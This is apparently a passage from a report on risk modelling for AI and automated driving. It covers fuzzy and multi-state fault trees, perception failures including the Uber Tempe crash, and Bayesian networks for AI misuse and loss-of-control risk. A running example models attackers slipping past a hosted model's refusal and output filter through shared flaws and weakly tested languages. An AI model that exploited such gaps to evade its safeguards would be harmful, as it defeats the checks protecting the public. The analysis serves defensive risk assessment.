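These results assume the lesser-leak rule, which can fail. If the model reveals only the first half of a recipe and the filter would delete exactly that half, the user gets nothing. If this happened whenever both leaks were partial, the probability of any leak would fall from 0.01 to 0.0036. The rule also requires the levels to have an order. This is a problem for loss of control, because nobody has established whether a brief, severe event is worse than a mild one that people can't stop.

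More levels also require more data. Fully describing how two safeguards fail together takes 3 probabilities if each has two levels and 8 if each has three. The extra probabilities describe the rarest failures, where dependence can matter most. If a single disguise caused every complete leak in both the model and the filter, the probability of a complete answer would be 0.02, 50 times the figure in the example.

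### Degrees, vague words and uncertain numbers

A multi-state tree represents failures of different sizes. Analysts easily confuse these with two other problems, which call for different remedies:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of degree | The filter lets half of a harmful answer through | More levels in the tree |
| Vague description | Two people read the same answer and disagree about whether it is "substantially helpful" | A sharper definition |
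| Uncertain probability | The company doesn't know whether the filter misses 5 or 20 percent of harmful answers | More testing |

The problems can occur together, since a company may have to decide what counts as a partial leak before it can test how often partial leaks happen. But a range of 5 to 20 percent for the filter's miss rate describes uncertainty about how often the filter misses, not how much of each answer it leaks. Murray and colleagues make a related distinction in their risk models, where an expert's range reflects the expert's uncertainty about a quantity rather than how much the quantity varies from case to case.

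### Passing ranges through the gates

Fuzzy fault trees are mainly a way to handle uncertain probabilities, though the fuzzy set theory behind them began as a way to handle vague words. Tanaka and colleagues introduced them in 1983. For each basic event, an expert gives a lowest, most plausible and highest probability, such as (0.05, 0.1, 0.2), instead of a single value. The analyst turns these into a triangular fuzzy number, whose membership degree is 1 at the most plausible value and falls linearly to 0 at the lowest and highest values.

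A rule called Zadeh's extension principle gives the degree for a result. The analyst considers every combination of inputs that would produce the result, gives each combination the lowest degree among its inputs, and keeps the highest of these. In practice, the analyst can save work by choosing a degree α and calculating with the ends of each input's α-cut, the interval of values whose degree is at least α.

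Suppose the failure probabilities of refusal and the filter both have the range (0.05, 0.1, 0.2), which lists the lowest, most plausible and highest values. An AND gate multiplies the two ranges value by value, which gives (0.0025, 0.01, 0.04). An OR gate gives (0.0975, 0.19, 0.36). If monitoring and the unprotected copy keep their exact probabilities of 0.2 and 0.001, the whole tree gives between 1.5 and 9 successes per 1,000 attempts, with 3 as the most plausible number.

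The result is no longer a triangle. At a degree of 0.5, each input lies between 0.075 and 0.15, so the product lies between 0.0056 and 0.0225. A triangle drawn through 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.04 would give 0.00625 to 0.025 at that degree. Many analysts use the triangle anyway because it is simpler. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* that this generally overestimates the probability of the top event, with no guaranteed limit on the error.

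Dang and colleagues prove that any program for ordinary fault trees can do the calculation correctly. The program runs twice for each α-cut, once with all the lower ends and once with all the upper ends, so ten cuts take 20 runs. On 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes, each calculation took less than three seconds. The proof requires that making a basic event more probable never makes the top event less probable. The priority-AND gates used in dynamic trees can break this condition, and Dang and colleagues leave dynamic trees for future work.

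Analysts can also use fuzzy numbers for the branches of event trees. Experts often give only words, such as "low" or "very high", and the analyst assigns a fuzzy number to each. *Interval-Valued Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis through Qualitative Data Processing* (2024) also gives some experts more weight than others, in case studies of contaminated chemical cargo and the loss of a ship's steering. Many analysts then convert each fuzzy number into a single probability before they solve the tree, which is convenient but leaves the experts' uncertainty out of the final answer.

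### What does a membership degree mean?

Critics object that fuzzy numbers have no operational meaning, because no observation could show that a membership degree is right or wrong. A miss rate of 0.1 can be tested, since it implies that the filter should miss about 100 of 1,000 harmful answers. If the company runs this test and the filter misses 160, the observed rate of 0.16 has a membership degree of 0.4 in the expert's range of (0.05, 0.1, 0.2), but the theory has no rule for judging whether the expert did well or badly.

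Users of fuzzy numbers reply that experts often lack the data for a full probability distribution, and that giving a rough range is more honest than giving a precise number. Dang and colleagues partly agree with the critics, writing that unclear or improvised definitions have made earlier results hard to interpret and unacceptable for safety-critical decisions. Their own definition makes the arithmetic exact, but they describe a membership degree both as how closely a number resembles "approximately 0.3" and as how much one trusts that the true value is that number. An analyst still has to say which meaning applies, because the first concerns a vague description and the second an uncertain probability.

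A better defence is that each α-cut gives a pair of bounds. If the miss rates of refusal and the filter both lie between 0.075 and 0.15, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is between 0.0056 and 0.0225. This holds whatever a degree of 0.5 means. But an analyst could get the same bounds from plain intervals. *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach To Quantifying Reliability Bounds* does something similar for corrosion, using confidence intervals, which do have a defined meaning.

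In fuzzy arithmetic, a high guess for one input never cancels a low guess for another, so the combined range may be wider than users expect. For ten safeguards in an AND gate, each with the range (0.05, 0.1, 0.2), the highest result is about a million times the lowest. For the 2026 bow-tie for loss of control, the method would give the full range of about 4 to 30 percent instead of the simulation's narrow interval. The wide range is more appropriate if the experts' errors share a cause, such as general optimism about safeguards. If the errors are independent, it makes the result look more uncertain than it is. Dang and colleagues say it remains an open question which method suits which situation.

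### Applications to AI systems

Published uses of these methods for AI are few and mostly untested. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (Herd, Kreutz and Trapp, 2025) applies fuzzy logic to the perception systems of automated vehicles, whose errors also vary in size. It argues that fault trees and Bayesian networks handle the many related conditions that affect perception poorly. Its running example shows that engineers can carry out the method, but not that the results are more accurate. The researchers' institute, Fraunhofer IKS, claims on its web page *Fuzzy Cause Tree* that the method captures uncertainty "far better than traditional methods", but gives no test results there.

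Multi-state or fuzzy fault trees for language model safeguards appear to be rare. A fuzzy model of generative AI risks in construction, presented at a conference in June 2026, used a survey of 136 construction experts but has no fault tree. Survey ratings are opinions about risk, so they can't validate a model without a comparison to actual incidents.

Language models could make expert ranges cheaper to produce, either by turning what experts say in ordinary language into numbers or by replacing the experts. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were interested because human experts are scarce and expensive, but some worried that the approach was new and lacked empirical validation. Passing such ranges through a fuzzy tree would add a second untested step.

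The company in the hosted-model example could test its experts' ranges. It could ask them for a range for the filter's miss rate on each of 50 kinds of harmful request, measure the actual rates, and count how many fall inside the ranges. If the experts had agreed beforehand that nine out of ten should, the company could tell whether the ranges were too narrow. Each range would then have a testable meaning, but it would also be an ordinary 90 percent interval, and the company would no longer need fuzzy numbers to describe it.

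## Fault trees for machine-learning perception in automated driving

Much like the company with its output filter, engineers who build automated cars have to find out how often a neural network misses something, and in which conditions. They have gone further than most in fitting learned components into fault trees, because the car industry already uses such trees for hardware and has written standards for the rest. These learned components handle perception, which means working out what is on the road from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

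### Why a missed pedestrian is not a random fault

Cameras burn out at random, and an analyst can look up how often a given type does so. A network that misses a pedestrian is usually working as built but gives the wrong output for that image. It would give the same output for the same image every time, in every car with the same software. The miss rate therefore depends on what the car encounters as well as on the network. If the car drives into low sun more often, the rate rises even though nothing in the car has changed.

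Engineers can't remove a perception system's errors one by one, as they would fix software bugs. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which lets the driver look away from the road until the car asks them to take over. It gives the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. No current perception system can meet this requirement every time, and intensive testing will always turn up exceptions.

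An analyst can still put the error in a fault tree, next to the older kinds of failure:

```
Car does not brake for a pedestrian
└── OR
    ├── Hardware fails at random
    ├── Software departs from its specification
    └── AND
        ├── A difficult condition occurs, such as low sun
        └── The network misses the pedestrian in that condition
```

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does something similar for a proximity alert that relies on a learned sign detector. One basic event covers random hardware failures and another covers "insufficient" performance by the detector, which may report a sign that isn't there or fail to confirm one that is. The probabilities in that tree are budgets taken from earlier work. They are requirements for the detector's reliability, which still has to be demonstrated.

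### How the standards divide the problem

Three standards cover different parts of this tree. Werling and colleagues find gaps in each for cars that don't rely on constant supervision by a driver:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults, meaning hardware or software that departs from its specification | Whether the specification is safe, and errors that nobody can fully remove |
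| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies, meaning perception or decisions that are not good enough for the situation | How to turn a risk limit for the whole car into a limit for each component |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning, especially training data and tools | The same step, since engineers must already have a target for the component |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. If nobody wrote a requirement for the car to slow down on bad roads, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so the analysis does not cover it.

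ISO 21448 adds the concept of a triggering condition, a circumstance such as glare or an unusual vehicle that exposes an insufficiency. In the tree above, it is the difficult condition under the AND gate. Several methods analyze faults and insufficiencies together. Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues present one that also estimates how likely each hazardous scenario is, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes another that extends fault trees and event trees to cover insufficiencies.

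Triggering conditions are easy to overlook when they act only in combination. Werling and colleagues show this with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects a car that is partly blocking the lane. Turning the blocking car by 30 degrees makes no difference when the automated car approaches at 8 metres per second, but it shortens the detection distance at 17. Engineers who start from the low speed and change one condition at a time don't find this effect in 100 trials, so they would leave the angle out of their fault tree. Testing all 16 combinations of four conditions six times each reveals the effect in 96 trials.

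### From a crash down to single frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the errors of one detector to the probability of a crash. They present the result as a safety argument, but its arithmetic is that of a fault tree. Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped car and doesn't brake in time because its lidar detector misses the obstacle. Redrawn with gates, the example looks like this:

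```
Crash into a stopped car after missed detections    0.00000022 per frame
└── AND
    ├── An approach to a stopped car ends in this frame   0.0022
    ├── Detector missed the car in at least 14 frames     0.0001
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── AND
    │       │   ├── Ordinary scene                        0.973
    │       │   └── At least 14 misses in such a scene    0.0000115
    │       └── AND
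    │           ├── Crowded scene                         0.043
    │           └── At least 14 misses in such a scene    0.00206
    └── The misses lead to a crash                        1
```

A frame is one lidar scan, and the detector processes ten a second. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) raises the question of whether a sensor that sees an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed. In this case it has not, because missing a single frame is harmless. Salay and colleagues derived the threshold of 14 consecutive missed frames from the car's tracking software and braking. The tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. They then used physics and simulation to show that, in the worst case, losing 0.48 seconds of braking, or about five more frames, is enough to cause a crash.

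The other numbers come from three kinds of source:

- **Assumption.** The car meets a stopped car at every intersection, and intersections are 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, and 1.11 / 500 is about 0.0022. The probability of 1 for a crash is also a deliberately cautious assumption.
- **Test data.** The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 crowded ones. The frames came from KITTI, a public collection recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer weather.
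- **Statistics.** Salay and colleagues replaced these rates with the upper ends of 99 percent confidence intervals, 6.7 and 11 percent. They then calculated the chance of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach, treating each frame as independent. (The two kinds of scene add up to more than 1 because their shares are upper limits too.)

The final figure is small because it is a probability per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, it allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. It is an upper limit built on cautious assumptions, so the car may crash less often, but the limit is far too high to show that the car is safe.

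The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for almost nine-tenths of the calculated risk because the sample of them is small. Three misses in 67 frames are consistent with a true miss rate as high as 11 percent, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with that rate. Using the measured rates instead of the upper limits would make the probability of 14 misses about 170 times lower. The tree helps engineers see that they should collect more crowded scenes before they try to improve the detector.

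The assumption that frames are independent is harder to justify. Salay and colleagues accept it for typical cars but acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector always fails to detect one stopped car in a thousand, perhaps because of an odd shape. The probability of at least 14 misses then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011. Yet these cars add only 0.1 percentage points to the average miss rate, or one or two frames in the test of 1,479, so the test would hardly reveal them. Salay and colleagues suggest a separate formula for atypical cars, but using it would require knowing how common they are.

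### Three sensors in the same fog

Car makers also multiply probabilities across sensors. In an example by Werling and colleagues, camera, radar and lidar each have their own network, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect an obstacle. Braking fails if two or more miss it:

**P(failure) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃**

In 1,000 imagined test encounters, the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1) / (tests + 2), so that a sensor with no recorded misses doesn't get a miss probability of zero. If the sensors miss independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the obstacle in the same encounter is about 0.000011.

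Independence saves an enormous amount of testing. Elsewhere in the paper, the example of a partly blocked lane allows one death per billion hours. The situation arises once in 50 hours and a collision kills somebody one time in ten, so braking may fail with a probability of at most 0.0000005. Engineers who tested only the whole car would need about two million encounters without a failure. If the sensors are independent, about 2,450 encounters in which none of them misses would be enough. (The voter with the test results above doesn't meet this limit. One of the paper's later examples prints the three miss rates ten times too small, which would make it appear to.)

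Fog can undo most of this improvement. Suppose one encounter in a hundred happens in fog, where the camera and the lidar each miss 10 percent of obstacles. In clear air every sensor misses 0.1 percent, and the radar does equally well in fog. Multiplying the sensors' average miss rates gives a failure probability of 0.000008. Calculating fog and clear air separately gives 0.000105, about 13 times as much. The radar's good performance hardly helps, because the vote fails whenever two sensors miss the obstacle.

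Weather is one of several shared causes of failure. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background, and that rain hides obstacles and lengthens the braking distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software that delays or freezes data before the car combines it, and calibration errors that shift positions while every sensor still appears to work normally.

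Measurements of how often the three sensors miss the same object appear to be rare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) finds that errors from networks using the same sensor are too correlated for redundancy to replace large amounts of testing. The result does not apply directly to different sensors, which rely on different physics, but the paper warns against assuming they are independent. BMW's engineers describe training each channel on separate data, which should remove some shared errors. They also condition their estimates on the scenario and represent shared causes in a Bayesian network. They use fault trees mainly for early indications of risk, because a yes/no event counts a late detection as a total failure even if the car still slows substantially.

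### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The table follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

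| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round |
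| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the system plans to slow gradually |

A fault tree built around missed detections would have counted this case as a success, because radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. At 44 mph, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, even within the software's limits on braking, so it could have stopped if it had started to brake about 2.1 seconds before impact.

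A more detailed perception tree would have included "wrong class" and "wrong predicted path". But the predicted path was wrong partly because the software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, which kept erasing the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing, and partly because it didn't allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Discarding the earlier positions was a design choice that the software carried out correctly, so an analyst looking for components that depart from their specification would have had no reason to list it.

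The same is true of the braking. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they made the system delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

Volvo's own emergency braking was one of two other safeguards that could have gone under an AND gate with the automated system, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would have avoided the woman in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Leaving both systems on would not have been a simple fix, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands.

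The operator was the other safeguard. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. Investigators found that she would have had time to react had she been watching. The typical 0.1 probability of operator failure would have been too low by a factor of at least three for this trip. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. Her probability of failure therefore wasn't independent of the car's. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

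The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. An analyst could now draw all of this as a fault tree, but before the crash it was hard to foresee that several parts, each working as its designers intended, would together leave nobody to brake. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have braked more than four seconds before impact, but this is Uber's own estimate for a case it already knew.

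### Models without an operating domain

Car makers can attempt these calculations because they limit where the car drives itself. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design the system. BMW's covers traffic jams on motorways at up to 60 km/h. If a scenario in the domain proves too dangerous, the maker can remove it. In one example, Werling and colleagues advise against automatic lane changes because the planned sensors could not make them safe enough. But they know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazards for a traffic-jam system. Uber's domain did not prevent the crash in Tempe, because it included dry, mapped roads at 45 mph and people crossing them.

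A general-purpose language model has no such boundary. Customers can ask about anything, in any language, and developers can connect the model to tools that its makers never tested. Salay and colleagues used the distance between intersections to estimate how often a situation arises, but nobody can make a similar estimate for each situation a general-purpose model might face.

Testing each condition separately still applies to the hosted model. Suppose its filter misses 5 percent of harmful answers in common languages and 55 percent in rare ones. If a tenth of harmful answers are in rare languages, the average is the 10 percent used earlier. But attackers will move to the languages in which the filter is weak, whereas fog doesn't become more common because a car sees badly in it. If all attackers switch and the other safeguards work as before, about 12 of 1,000 misuse attempts succeed instead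 of 3. For misuse, the company should therefore plan around the miss rate in the worst condition an attacker can choose.

The company can also define a limited domain for its model. It could block answers in languages for which it hasn't tested the filter, or offer a version of the model that only handles hotel bookings and can't run code. Each restriction removes whole branches from the tree if the company can enforce it. Uber's software enforced a restriction on location by preventing operators from switching on automated driving away from a mapped route. A written instruction to the model to discuss only bookings is weaker, because an attacker can try to get the model to ignore it.

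## Bayesian networks and influence diagrams in place of trees

BMW's engineers use a Bayesian network for the causes that several sensors share, and the company in the hosted-model example can do the same for the flaw that its model and filter share. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows. The variables that point to a node are its parents, and each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

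**P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁, given its parents) × … × P(xₙ, given its parents)**

An event tree conditions each step on everything before it, while a Bayesian network conditions each node only on its parents. An analyst who leaves out an arrow is therefore claiming that one variable does not directly affect another.

### Converting a fault tree

Any ordinary fault tree can become a Bayesian network, as Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees*, showed. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, give the steps:

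1. Each basic event becomes a root node, which has no parents, and keeps its probability. An event that appears in several places in the tree becomes a single node with several arrows.
2. Each gate becomes a node, with arrows from its inputs.
3. The table for an AND gate contains a 1 where all the parents occur and a 0 everywhere else. The table for an OR gate contains a 0 where none of them occurs and a 1 everywhere else.

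For the original hosted-model tree, this gives four root nodes and two gate nodes, and the same answer of 3 successes per 1,000 attempts. To include the shared flaw, with a fifth of each safeguard's failures coming from it, the analyst adds one node and two arrows:

| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C: attempt hits the shared flaw | None | 0.02 |
| R: model fails to refuse | C | 1 if C occurs, otherwise 0.0816 |
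| F: output filter misses | C | 1 if C occurs, otherwise 0.0816 |
| M: monitoring acts too late | None | 0.2 |
| W: attacker holds a copy | None | 0.001 |
| Hosted attack succeeds | R, F, M | 1 if all three occur, otherwise 0 |
| Misuse attempt succeeds | Hosted attack, W | 1 if either occurs, otherwise 0 |

The network gives 6.3 successes per 1,000 attempts, the same as the fault tree that includes the flaw. The first five rows contain seven probabilities, whereas a full description of how five yes/no events depend on one another needs 31.

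### From evidence back to causes

Fault tree analysts usually calculate forward, from basic events to the top event. In a network, an analyst can fix any node at an observed value and recalculate all the others. Suppose the company sees that the model has failed to refuse a request. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the flaw:

**P(C, given R) = P(R, given C) × P(C) / P(R) = 1 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2**

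The flaw is now ten times as likely as before, which raises the filter's chance of missing from 0.1 to about 0.27. The filter always misses if the flaw is present and misses with probability 0.0816 otherwise, so the new chance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0816. A tree that treats the events as independent would leave the chance at 0.1. If the filter then blocks the answer, the probability of the flaw drops to 0, because the flaw would have disabled the filter too.

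After a successful misuse attempt, the probability of the flaw is 0.64. If investigators then find that the attacker held an unprotected copy, the probability falls back to 0.02 because the copy is enough to explain the success, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

Portinale and Bobbio apply the same kind of reasoning to an industrial controller with three parallel channels, which fails if at least two channels fail. After 400,000 hours, an input unit is slightly more likely to have failed than an output unit (0.106 against 0.093). But if the whole controller has failed, an output unit is more likely to have failed than an input unit (0.204 against 0.172). This is because the input side has more redundancy, so a broken input unit is less likely to have brought the system down. A repair crew that used the original probabilities would first check the unit less likely to have failed.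 Portinale and Bobbio acknowledge that a fault tree can also yield some of these figures, though the usual software doesn't report them.

### Gates that are only probable

A gate in a fault tree always passes the fault upward when its condition holds. In a Bayesian network, the analyst can replace the 1s and 0s that represent the gate with other probabilities. In Portinale and Bobbio's example, the controller can lose both of its power supplies and still run on a spare that it shares with other systems. The spare is free 30 percent of the time, so losing both supplies stops the controller with probability 0.7.

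They use a noisy-OR gate for this. Each cause i has a probability cᵢ of producing the effect by itself, and a "leak" probability covers causes that the model leaves out. If causes 1 to k are present, the formula is:

**P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − c₁) × … × (1 − cₖ)**

With a leak of 0.0001, the loss of both supplies stops the controller with probability 1 − 0.9999 × 0.3 = 0.70003. Portinale and Bobbio present the leak as a way to handle unknown common causes. For AI safeguards, it is a weak substitute for giving the common cause its own node. A leak on the top event raises the overall probability, much like a catch-all node in ASI-PATH, but it doesn't make the filter more likely to miss after the model fails to refuse.

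An attacker who gets past all three of the hosted model's safeguards might still receive wrong instructions. If that happens 30 percent of the time, the hosted route has a c of 0.7. An attacker with their own copy of the model can keep asking until an answer works, so W keeps a c of 1. Expected successes then fall from 6.3 to 4.7 per 1,000 attempts.

Nodes can also have more than two states, and one component's failure can damage another. In the controller, a power supply can be working, dead or delivering too much voltage, and too much voltage from one supply destroys a processor with probability 2/3. If both supplies deliver too much voltage, a processor fails with probability 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89.

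An analyst who uses this flexibility loses minimal cut sets, which make sense only if a combination of failures is certain to cause the top event. Portinale and Bobbio suggest ranking complete diagnoses, which list every component as failed or working. Even with ordinary gates, these diagnoses can differ from the minimal cut sets. For the controller, the 18th most probable diagnosis is that all three processors have failed and everything else works, which isn't a minimal cut set because two failed processors are enough to cause the top event.

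### Choosing a safeguard with an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node. A decision node lists a decision-maker's options, and a value node gives each outcome a score, such as a cost in dollars. An arrow from a decision to an event means the choice changes the event's probabilities. An arrow from an event to a decision means the decision-maker will know how the event turned out before choosing. Barrett and Baum borrowed decision nodes to represent interventions in ASI-PATH, but without probabilities or values, an analyst can't use the nodes to choose an intervention.

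Suppose each successful misuse attempt does $100,000 of damage and the hosted model faces 1,000 attempts a year. The company can pay $200,000 a year for a filter that is as accurate as the old one but shares no flaw with the model. It can also pay $150,000 for more monitoring staff, which lowers M from 0.2 to 0.1. It doesn't know whether the present filter shares a flaw with the model, and considers both cases equally likely. The total yearly costs, including damage, are:

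| Option | No shared flaw | Shared flaw (β = 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $300,000 | $630,000 | $465,000 |
| Buy the separate filter | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Hire monitoring staff | $350,000 | $515,000 | $432,500 |
| Do both | $550,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 |

If the company doesn't know whether the flaw exists, it should hire staff, even though another option would be better in either case. If it could first run a test that reveals whether the flaw exists, it would change nothing in one case and buy the filter in the other, at an average cost of $400,000. That is $32,500 less than the average cost of hiring staff, so the test is worth up to that amount.

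The result depends heavily on the value node. If each success did only $50,000 of damage, changing nothing would be the cheapest option whether or not the flaw existed, and the test would be worth nothing. For a catastrophe, people may find it harder to agree on the value node than on any of the probabilities.

### A network for cyber risk thresholds

AI developers already make decisions of this kind when they judge whether a model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the thresholds for cyberattacks in developers' safety frameworks. Most draw a yes/no line at some capability and use undefined words such as "meaningful". Many also compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with attackers who have no AI, so each of a series of small increases in danger can look acceptable.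 A few developers give numbers. Magic, for example, bases its threshold partly on a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks.

Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network whose final node is the threshold, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Their sample threshold is that AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up, or changes the threat landscape dramatically. They break this down into kinds of attack and use phishing as their case study. One node is the increase in the number of phishing attacks due to AI. It has four states and may depend on how easily attackers can get AI tools and how well detection works. Other nodes cover how convincing the messages are, how well attackers tailor them to victims, and how much of the attack is automated. Defences such as email filtering have their own nodes.

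The probabilities would come from benchmarks, red teaming, threat intelligence, past incidents, behavioral studies, and experts. An expert's estimate would count as if it came from a data set whose size reflects the expert's confidence. For example, suppose an expert estimates that 30 percent of employees would open a certain kind of message, and this estimate has the weight of 20 observations. If 40 of 80 employees open it in a trial, the combined estimate is (6 + 40) / 100, or 46 percent.

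With the tables filled in, analysts could work backward from a crossed threshold to its likely causes, vary one input at a time to find which matters most, or enter a hypothetical advance in AI to see how the estimated risk changes. Wisakanto and colleagues also consider such networks promising for overlapping risk pathways.

Most of this is still a proposal. Jackson and colleagues drew an illustrative phishing network, which ends with an employee opening a malicious email, and built "toy" models. They don't estimate how close any real AI model is to the threshold. The main obstacle, they write, is that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. They cite an experiment in which fully automated phishing got 54 percent of its targets to click, the same as human experts, compared with 12 percent for traditional attacks. That is good evidence for one node and one system,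 but an analyst can't work out from it what probability to enter for a newer model with a higher benchmark score. The cyber-attack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* are also Bayesian networks, and they use expert estimates for these probabilities.

The advantages of Bayesian networks over fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation are that they show dependencies openly and can be updated from evidence at any node. Jackson and colleagues argue that networks suit AI better because fault trees are static and simulation typically needs historical data, but this overstates the contrast. A fault tree is a special case of a network, and the simulations of cyber-attacks described earlier ran on experts' estimates. Networks cope with scarce data only by accepting expert judgment, as the other methods do.

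### Mapping the whole debate

The earlier *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a much larger network, which maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI and builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast capabilities might grow, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, and finally the effects of safety research and the ways people could lose control. The first version of the software could accept probabilities, but the map was mainly a guide to what people disagree about.

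The project's quantitative version uses a much narrower argument. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* turns Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive influence diagram in which readers can enter their own estimates. Experts in this field may give 15 and 80 percent for the same event, and neither would accept the average of 47.5 percent. The model therefore includes a second layer of uncertainty for the spread among experts.

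The article suggests that a shared model could help opponents agree, as one did in a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After decades of deadlock, 20 of 22 organisations accepted the same plan. But they were choosing between options for existing platforms, whereas people debating AI also disagree about which events belong in the diagram.

Participants in a workshop on the model thought that "$1 trillion of damage" was an unnatural stage in some takeovers, such as one in which people hand power to an AI that gains its resources legally. They also pointed out that alignment can be hard and still succeed in some projects, so anyone estimating the later premises must average over worlds with and without safe AI systems to help with defence. Several wanted to split Carlsmith's third premise in two, with one node for how likely people are to build misaligned systems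 and another for how hard it is to build aligned ones.

### Tables, loops and disputed arrows

A yes/no node with n yes/no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so each new parent doubles the table. Ten parents require 1,024. Software fills in the tables for ordinary AND and OR gates, but somebody has to estimate the probabilities in other tables. With four states per node, as in the phishing example, five parents produce 1,024 combinations, each needing three probabilities.

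Noisy-OR reduces the 1,024 numbers to 11, one for each cause and one for the leak, by assuming that each cause works separately. If flawless writing alone persuades 10 percent of victims and personal details alone persuade another 10 percent, noisy-OR gives 19 percent for a message with both. If the combination really persuades 40 percent, the noisy-OR estimate is less than half the true rate.

A Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, such as when a better filter leads attackers to invent new disguises, which make the filter less effective, which leads the company to retrain it. To represent this loop, the analyst needs a copy of the network for each period, called a time slice, with arrows from this month's filter to next month's attackers. The result is a dynamic Bayesian network. *RADYBAN* (Bobbio, Codetta Raiteri and colleagues, 2008) describes software that converts dynamic fault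 trees into this form. Seven nodes over twelve months become 84, and the analyst also has to estimate how each month affects the next.

More data doesn't always show where the arrows should go. Suppose tests show that the hosted model's filter misses 10 percent of harmful answers overall and 26.5 percent of those that get past refusal. These results fit a shared flaw with arrows to both safeguards, but they also fit an arrow straight from refusal to the filter, perhaps because a model that has been talked into helping also words its answer innocently. The two diagrams predict different results if new training halves the model's failures to refuse but leaves any shared flaw in place. Expected successes would fall from 6.3 to 5.5 per 1,000 attempts with a shared flaw, and to 3.6 with the direct arrow. The company would have to change the training and measure again to find out which diagram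 is right.

### Several simple models

Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams all have supporters. Jackson and colleagues report that the 22 experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling reached no consensus on which method suits which kind of AI risk. They add that if two groups model the same risk with different methods, comparing the results is a separate problem.

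The participants doubted that current data justify more detailed models. A large network can look precise even when its output depends heavily on a few poorly supported guesses. They came closer to agreement on using several models, for two reasons. First, different decisions need different models. A regulator enforcing a limit needs a cautious upper estimate, while a company ranking its safeguards may need only to know which one helps more. Second, agreement between models built on different assumptions is reassuring, and disagreement shows which assumption matters.

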